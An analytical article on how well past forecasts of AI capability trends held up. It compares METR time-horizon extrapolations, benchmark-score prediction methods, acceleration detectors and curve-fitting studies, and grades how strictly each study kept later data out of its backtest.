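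| Doubling time | Model | Forecast (minutes) | Error against first value (doublings) | Error against revised value (doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | GPT-5 | 101 | +0.45 | +1.09 |
| 7 months | Claude Opus 4.5 | 144 | +1.00 | +1.15 |
| 4 months | GPT-5 | 150 | −0.12 | +0.51 |
| 4 months | Claude Opus 4.5 | 279 | +0.05 | +0.20 |
| 104 days | GPT-5 | 176 | −0.35 | +0.28 |
| 104 days | Claude Opus 4.5 | 364 | −0.33 | −0.19 |

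The new starting value raises every forecast by only 5%, or 0.08 doublings. The choice of trend matters far more. On the first values, extrapolating the recent trend as METR had published it would have given forecasts a third of a doubling too high for both models, whereas the near-perfect forecast required a number from July.

Which fast trend is more accurate also depends on the version of the outcome used. Against the first values, the average absolute error is 0.09 doublings for the four-month trend and 0.34 for the 104-day trend. Against the revised values, the errors are 0.35 and 0.23.

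The revised values are also out of date, because a correction on 3 March 2026 lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, or 0.32 doublings (METR, 2026). If Claude Opus 4.5 lost the full 20%, its time horizon would be 256 minutes, and the four-month forecast of 279 minutes would be slightly too high instead of slightly too low. The first values need checking too, because METR's evaluation report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gave 162 minutes, while METR's January table lists 173 as the old estimate.

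#### Intervals and dates

METR (2026) says its error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction, or one doubling, and wider for models like Claude Opus 4.5. Most of the errors in the table are smaller than that. The seven-month forecasts, 101 and 144 minutes, fall within METR's original intervals (68–281 and 110–1,268) but below both revised intervals (117–480 and 170–729). An analyst could therefore conclude that the long-run trend held up within the margin of error or that it failed twice, depending on whether they used the original or revised outcomes.

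METR gave a 95% range of 171 to 249 days for the long-run doubling time. Starting from 59 minutes, this implies 93 to 115 minutes for GPT-5 and 126 to 178 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Both outcomes were above these ranges in either version. The ranges were too narrow for a forecast because they cover only uncertainty about the growth rate. A forecast interval also has to allow for measurement noise, models that land above or below the trend, and changes in the trend.

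The seven-month trend reaches 138 minutes on 11 November 2025, 96 days after GPT-5 came out, and 289 minutes on 25 June 2026, 213 days after Claude Opus 4.5 came out. The 104-day trend reaches each level about five weeks before the corresponding model's release.

#### Release dates or calendar dates

The calculation so far has used one piece of hindsight, because nobody in March 2025 knew that OpenAI would release a record-setting model on 7 August. To avoid this, the analyst can forecast the highest time horizon that METR will have published by fixed dates. The highest was still GPT-5's 138 minutes on 30 September 2025, and it was Claude Opus 4.5's 289 minutes on 31 December.

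Extending the seven-month trend to those dates gives 120 and 163 minutes, with errors of +0.20 and +0.83 doublings. The 104-day trend gives 252 and 466 minutes, with errors of −0.87 and −0.69. The average error is 0.51 doublings for the slower trend and 0.78 for the faster one. On release dates, with the same first values, the faster trend had the smaller average error, 0.34 compared with 0.73. The ranking changes because a line through record-setting models predicts how good a new record will be on the day it arrives. Between records, the best published figure stays flat while the line keeps rising, so testing on a fixed date favors slower trends.

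Moving the origin can have the same effect. By 30 June 2025 METR had added OpenAI's o3, which came out on 16 April and has an old estimate of 94 minutes. Extended from o3 without refitting, the seven-month doubling trend gives 136 minutes for GPT-5, almost exactly the first published value, and 194 for Claude Opus 4.5. The 104-day doubling trend gives 200 and 413. Scored on release dates again, the average errors are 0.30 for the slower trend and 0.52 for the faster one, so the slower trend does better, reversing the March result. Both origins are scored on the same two outcomes, so they aren't independent tests, and choosing between the trends would take many more origins and outcomes.

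## What published backtests of AI progress did and found

Five studies from 2025 and 2026 tested or compared forecasts of AI capabilities on past data. None describes rebuilding the data as it stood at each forecast origin, so even the stricter ones are pseudo-out-of-sample tests. But one also published forecasts for January 2026 eleven months in advance, and the outcomes are now known.

### Six ways to predict a benchmark score

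Pimpale and colleagues compared six methods for predicting how well the best models would score on a benchmark. Two of the methods go straight from training compute or release date to the score. The other four first predict a general measure of capability and then convert it into a score. One such measure is the model's Chatbot Arena rating. The other is the *first principal component* of its benchmark scores, the single weighted combination that accounts for most of the differences between models. In these two-step methods, capability $z$ follows a straight line in the input $x$, and the score $y$ follows an S-shaped curve in $z$:

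$$z = cx + d, \qquad y = \sigma(ez + f)$$

They fitted the straight line only to models that set a record and the S-shaped curve to all models.

The test used 38 open-weight models from 2023 and 2024, with scores on six benchmarks. Pimpale and colleagues sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The table gives the root mean square error for record-setting models only. An error of 0.082 means that predictions typically missed by about 8 percentage points.

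| Intermediate step | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| First principal component | 0.105 | 0.082 |

They took some care to keep later information out. At each step they recalculated the principal component from the models available so far, leaving out the benchmark they were trying to predict. But the scores and ratings seem to come from a single later snapshot, because the published data include only one rating and one set of scores per model. The oldest group consists almost entirely of models from 2023, yet it has scores on MMLU-Pro, which came out in 2024, so nobody could have made the first round of MMLU-Pro forecasts at the time. The Arena ratings of those old models also depend on votes from matches against newer ones.

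The snapshot also contains some odd values. For example, Qwen2.5-72B has a score of 1% on a set of hard mathematics problems, while its predecessor Qwen2-72B has 38%. The grading software probably failed to recognize the newer model's answers. The test counts only record-setting models, so an error like this can remove a model from the list of outcomes unnoticed.

Pimpale and colleagues report no baseline that assumes zero progress. A rough one, calculated from their data by carrying forward the best score from before each test group, has an error of about 0.06 to 0.09, depending on how one averages across groups and benchmarks. The best of the six methods is therefore not clearly better than a forecast of no change, at least over these short test periods, some of which lasted only two months. Pimpale and colleagues acknowledge that they have little evidence about longer horizons.

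The ranking of the methods is also uncertain, because each method's error was calculated from only a few record-setting models. Forecasting through the Arena rating gave the second-best result when the input was release date and the worst when it was compute. For their real forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues used release date and Arena rating, because many leading models lacked published compute figures or a full set of benchmark scores.

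### The forecasts for January 2026

They made two forecasts for each of two benchmarks, one for models on a simple scaffold and one for the best publicly reported result. The table compares the forecasts with recorded scores for models released by January 2026.

| Benchmark | Setup | Forecast | Recorded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Simple scaffold | 54% | 77.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Best public result | 87% | 80.9% |
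| Cybench | Simple scaffold | 55% | 55%, possibly more |
| Cybench | Best public result | 66% | Uncertain, probably above 66% |

Both SWE-bench scores are for Claude Opus 4.5. There's AI For That's *SWE-bench Verified* gives Anthropic's own figure of 80.9%, dated 24 November 2025. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)* gives the lower figure, dated February 2026. That run used mini-SWE-agent, a minimal program that SWE-bench uses to compare models on equal terms. It is the closest match to the simple scaffold in the forecast, though the run may have allowed more steps than the original limit of 50 messages.

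The forecast for the best result was therefore 6 percentage points too high, and the forecast for a simple scaffold was 24 points too low. Measured in doublings of the odds of success, the errors were 0.7 and 1.6. Pimpale and colleagues had expected a gap of 33 points between the two setups, but for Claude Opus 4.5 it was 3 points. A likely reason is that developers had begun training models to work as agents, so the models needed less help from the scaffold.

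They had warned that both forecasts might be too low because the forecasts did not account for models that use extra computing power to reason. Of the 17 models they ran themselves, only o1 and o1-mini were of that kind. Their data also date the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo to November 2023 and the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to March 2022, apparently the release dates of earlier versions. Putting later results at earlier dates flattens a trend, so this may have lowered the forecasts a little.

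The outcome on Cybench is harder to establish. TakeoverBench lists Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, at 55%. But AI World describes successive versions of Claude Opus 4 scoring in the 60s, 70s and 90s, which would probably put Claude Opus 4.5 above 66% by November. The scores may also cover different sets of problems. Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 37 of the 40 problems, while TakeoverBench's 55% matches 22 correct out of 40 but no whole number out of 37.

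Pimpale and colleagues also forecast that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would reach 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. This was close, as Inside Job's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists Claude Mythos Preview at 93.9% in April. For a simple scaffold, they expected 90% in January 2028. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5 at 97% with mini-SWE-agent by 1 September 2026, at least 16 months before the forecast date.

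They expected the best Cybench score to reach 90% in December 2026, with an interval starting in April of that year. According to AI World, versions of Claude Opus 4 had already passed 90% when Claude Mythos solved every problem on its first attempt. Claude Mythos was on the SWE-bench list by April, so the best score passed 90% at least eight months early, and probably before the interval began. Their interval for matching human experts on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, runs from August 2025 to May 2033, which is so wide that almost any outcome would fall inside it.

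These are the only forecasts in the five studies that people published before the outcome. Their results are mixed and could not be inferred from the backtest. The typical error of about 10 points over a few months did not indicate that one forecast would miss by 24 points over eleven months.

### A straight line from September 2024

Ho and colleagues, whose method underlies the ECI, tested how well a forecast made at the start of September 2024 would have done. They extended the trend in the best models' capabilities in a straight line, which slightly underestimated capabilities over the following year. Every model that set a record after the forecast date was a reasoning model. Ho and colleagues say they chose the date for this reason and call it, in a sense, the most pessimistic choice.

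Their published numbers allow a rough estimate of the error. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 1.81 on their capability scale. The best models had improved by 0.352 units a year until spring 2024. Continuing at that rate gives about 2.21 for August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, but they estimate GPT-5 at 2.65. At the average pace they found since 2023, 0.55 units a year, that gap equals more than nine months of progress. Their own line may have come closer, because they fitted it to all the record-setting models up to the origin instead of starting from the latest one.

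This example shows how a trend forecast fails at a sudden change, but one hand-picked origin isn't enough to tell how often that happens. Ho and colleagues also describe cutting off the trend at the origin without re-estimating the capabilities behind it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's estimated capability of 1.81 comes from a fit to their full late-2025 dataset, which includes benchmarks that didn't exist in September 2024.

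They began their main record in 2023 because earlier data are sparse, and they admit that this risks overfitting. When they included earlier models, growth fell to 0.42 units a year and the forecast from September 2024 missed by more.

#### The acceleration that didn't quite count

Ho and colleagues also built a detector for sudden accelerations. It fits two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint estimated from the data, and raises an alarm if the second line is at least twice as steep as the first. It put the breakpoint in the historical record at April 2024 (March, according to the chart's caption). The slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a factor of 1.95, so the detector raised no alarm.

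The difference between 1.95 and 2 is too small to mean much. But the factor fell to about 1.7 with the longer record, so the near miss also depends on the choice of starting year. They ran the detector once, on data up to late 2025, so the result doesn't show what it would have found in late 2024 or early 2025, when a warning would have been more useful.

To estimate how fast the detector works, they simulated AI progress with and without an acceleration. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months, but the simulation assumes that every model's benchmark scores are published without delay. In simulations with no acceleration, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record.

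Suppose the detector never missed a real acceleration. An alarm would then multiply the odds of one by

$$\frac{1}{0.38} \approx 2.6$$

Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that an acceleration was under way should therefore raise that to about 72% after an alarm. Ho and colleagues recommend using the detector only to flag cases for further investigation.

### Eight curves and four measures

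Epoch AI's analysis from April 2026 is the most systematic of the five. It tests whether AI progress has accelerated by comparing how well eight curves predict data not yet used to fit them. The slowest-growing curve is a single straight line, and the fastest is a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. The curves in between include a quadratic, an exponential, a line with one bend, and separate lines for reasoning models and other models.

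Epoch AI applied the curves to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. The first forecasts were made as of June 2024 for the ECI, January 2024 for the time horizon, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. Epoch AI then added one observation at a time, refitted every curve and measured the errors at several forecast horizons. It had chosen six months as the main horizon in advance, which prevents anyone from picking the horizon that favors a preferred curve.

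The pair of separate lines did best on the ECI, the time horizon and mathematics. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI doesn't claim to know the exact shape of the trend. On WeirdML, a single straight line did best. This may be because WeirdML allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools. But the WeirdML series also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

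#### Could anyone have used the winning curve?

The winning curve has four coefficients:

$$y = \begin{cases} a_0 + b_0 t & \text{for other models} \\ a_1 + b_1 t & \text{for reasoning models} \end{cases}$$

A forecaster in January or June 2024 had no reasoning models from which to estimate $a_1$ and $b_1$. OpenAI released the first in September 2024, and the next one to set a record on METR's measure came that December. Even then, a forecaster would have had only two points to fit a line to. Epoch AI doesn't explain how it scored this curve at the earlier origins.

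A forecaster would also have had to guess which kind of model would set the next record. That was fairly easy by early 2025, but in mid-2024 the distinction would have meant little to most people. A rule like the one Orphanides and van Norden applied to their 1973 break might allow a backtest to separate models by kind from early 2025 onward.

The line with one bend is a fairer test, because it adds a bend only where a standard statistical rule, applied to the data up to each origin, supports one. Epoch AI's broader finding of an acceleration doesn't depend on the split, since other accelerating curves also did well. But the winning curve's result doesn't show how accurate a forecaster could have been.

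#### Current values at old origins

Epoch AI refitted the curves at each origin but took the capability scores from current data. It does not describe refitting the ECI for June 2024. For the time horizon, it used METR's January 2026 revision, which had made growth since 2023 look faster. The best current measurements are a reasonable choice for Epoch AI's question, whether progress accelerated, but not for judging whether someone in 2024 could have foreseen the acceleration.

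One of Epoch AI's four ways of preparing the data has a subtler leak. It fills in the days between two records by drawing a straight line from one to the next. If one record scores 140 and the next scores 150 a hundred days later, the value on day 50 is 145. Nobody could have known this value on day 50, because it depends on a model that had not been released. The other three ways led to the same broad conclusions, so the leak probably matters little.

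The three measures that show an acceleration also overlap. The mathematics index draws on FrontierMath, MATH Level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME, which all feed into the ECI too. Epoch AI notes that the three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers can easily train for better scores. The finding may not extend to work that is harder to check.

There is also less data than the number of forecast origins suggests, because fewer than four non-overlapping six-month periods fit between June 2024 and April 2026. To check how robust each winner was, Epoch AI dropped one observation or one block of data at a time and looked at whether another curve took the lead. It describes this check as an approximate guide, not a formal test.

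### The case for a plateau

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, from February 2026, reaches almost the opposite conclusion from similar data. The paper fits an S-shaped curve to METR's original time horizons for 15 record-setting models. Growth on such a curve is fastest at the *inflection point* and slows afterwards. The fitted inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared.

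The S-shaped curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, but both errors are in-sample. The paper acknowledges this and says the small dataset made it inevitable. I doubt it was, since Epoch AI ran a rolling test on METR's measure two months later.

The comparison also favors the S-shaped curve because the error is measured in minutes. The paper fitted that curve to minutes, while METR fitted its exponential to logarithms. An error of 27 square minutes corresponds to a typical miss of about five minutes, which is trivial for GPT-5 but 150 times GPT-2's time horizon of two seconds.

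The simple S-shaped curve failed within weeks, when METR's estimate for a new model far exceeded the ceiling the curve implied. An S-shaped curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, in this case June 2025. The models on either side of that date, o3 and GPT-5, had original time horizons of 94 and 138 minutes, so the ceiling should be roughly three to four and a half hours. METR's later estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. METR had already published an estimate of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the paper, but that model is not among the paper's 15.

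The paper's main model is more elaborate. It treats a model's time horizon $h$ as the product of its basic ability $b$ and a boost from reasoning $r$, each of which follows its own S-shaped curve over time:

$$h = \gamma_1\, b\,(1 + \gamma_2\, r)$$

A series of such technologies can look exponential for years, because each new one takes over as the last one levels off. The fit put the inflection point for basic ability in November 2024 and for reasoning in June 2026. The fit's forecast stays close to METR's long-run exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. Both forecasts were already far too low by February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 came out. The long-run trend gives a time horizon of about three hours for that month, a quarter of METR's estimate for the model.

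*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* makes clear that the plateau is also an assumption of its model, not a finding. In the model, progress levels off unless someone adds another technology to the equation. The paper offers the model as a plausible alternative, not a firm forecast. Its warning about trusting a good fit is sound, and it applies to the paper's own curves too.

Epoch AI's test doesn't settle the matter either, because none of its eight curves levels off towards a ceiling. The line with one bend could have turned downwards, but a proper comparison would also test an S-shaped curve from the same starting points.

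### Predicting new models from the previous generation

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026) tests whether the way a model solves the easy problems of a saturated benchmark predicts how well it would do on harder ones. This is closer to estimating current ability than to forecasting, because the model already exists and has already answered the easy problems.

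The study divides models into half-year periods and predicts each period's models from those of the period before. Problems count as easy if the three strongest earlier models all solved them. In the most successful method, a language model judges which of two correct solutions came from the more capable model. The judge comes from the earlier period, so it is unlikely to have information about the models it is judging. For each period it predicts, the study selects the judge again, using only its accuracy on the earlier models.

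Across 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, this method had a mean squared error of 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that gave every new model the average capability of the earlier ones. The advantage was smaller over a longer history. Science and mathematics were each tested over five periods, going back to early 2024. Across these ten tests, the method's error averaged 0.83 and the baseline's averaged 1.28, and the method failed to beat the baseline in four.

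The worst failure came in mathematics in early 2025, when judges from late 2024 first scored reasoning models. The error was 0.24 for three models of the older kind but 6.20 for five reasoning models, because the judges placed all five 2.1 to 3.0 units too low on a scale where most models from early 2026 fall between 1 and 2. Hiding the reasoning text cut the error to 3.37, so the unfamiliar text explained only part of it. A simpler method that used features such as answer length had an error of 578.

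Accuracy also fell as the earlier models got older. For science in early 2026, the error was 0.25 with models from the previous half-year, 0.47 with models from early 2025, and 10.39 with models from 2023.

The baseline is easy to beat because it assumes no progress. By a rough calculation from the study's overall capability estimates, adding the previous half-year's average gain to the baseline would have cut its squared error in early 2026 from about 1.15 to 0.14 for coding and from about 0.85 to 0.13 for cybersecurity. In mathematics, it would have predicted too much progress. The estimates use a slightly different scale from the study's main results, but they suggest that much of the method's advantage in coding and cybersecurity could come from expecting any growth at all.

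*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* still uses some later information in its test. It estimates the difficulty of each problem once, from the answers of all models up to 2026, and uses those estimates in every period. The pool of mathematics problems also includes contests from 2025 and 2026, so a judge from 2023 may have compared solutions to problems written after 2023.

### How much each study froze

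In the table, "frozen" means an ingredient used only what was available at the forecast origin. The forecasts by Pimpale and colleagues for January 2026 have their own row because they are a stricter test than the backtest in the same paper.

| Study | Scores and ratings | Fitted coefficients | Choice of method and origin | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pimpale and colleagues, forecasts for January 2026 | Frozen | Frozen | Frozen, but with no rule for which published score would count | Strict |
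| Epoch AI, April 2026 | Not frozen | Frozen, except that the winning curve needs reasoning models | Horizon chosen in advance, curves chosen in 2026 | Moderate |
| *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* | Earlier models and judges frozen, problem difficulties not | Frozen, apart from the difficulties | Judge chosen at each origin, methods chosen in 2026 | Moderate |
| Pimpale and colleagues, backtest | Not frozen | Frozen | Six methods compared on the same test data | Moderate |
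| Ho and colleagues, forecast from September 2024 | Not frozen | Trend frozen, capability estimates not | Origin chosen because of what followed | Weak |
| *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* | Not frozen | Not frozen | Not frozen | In-sample only |
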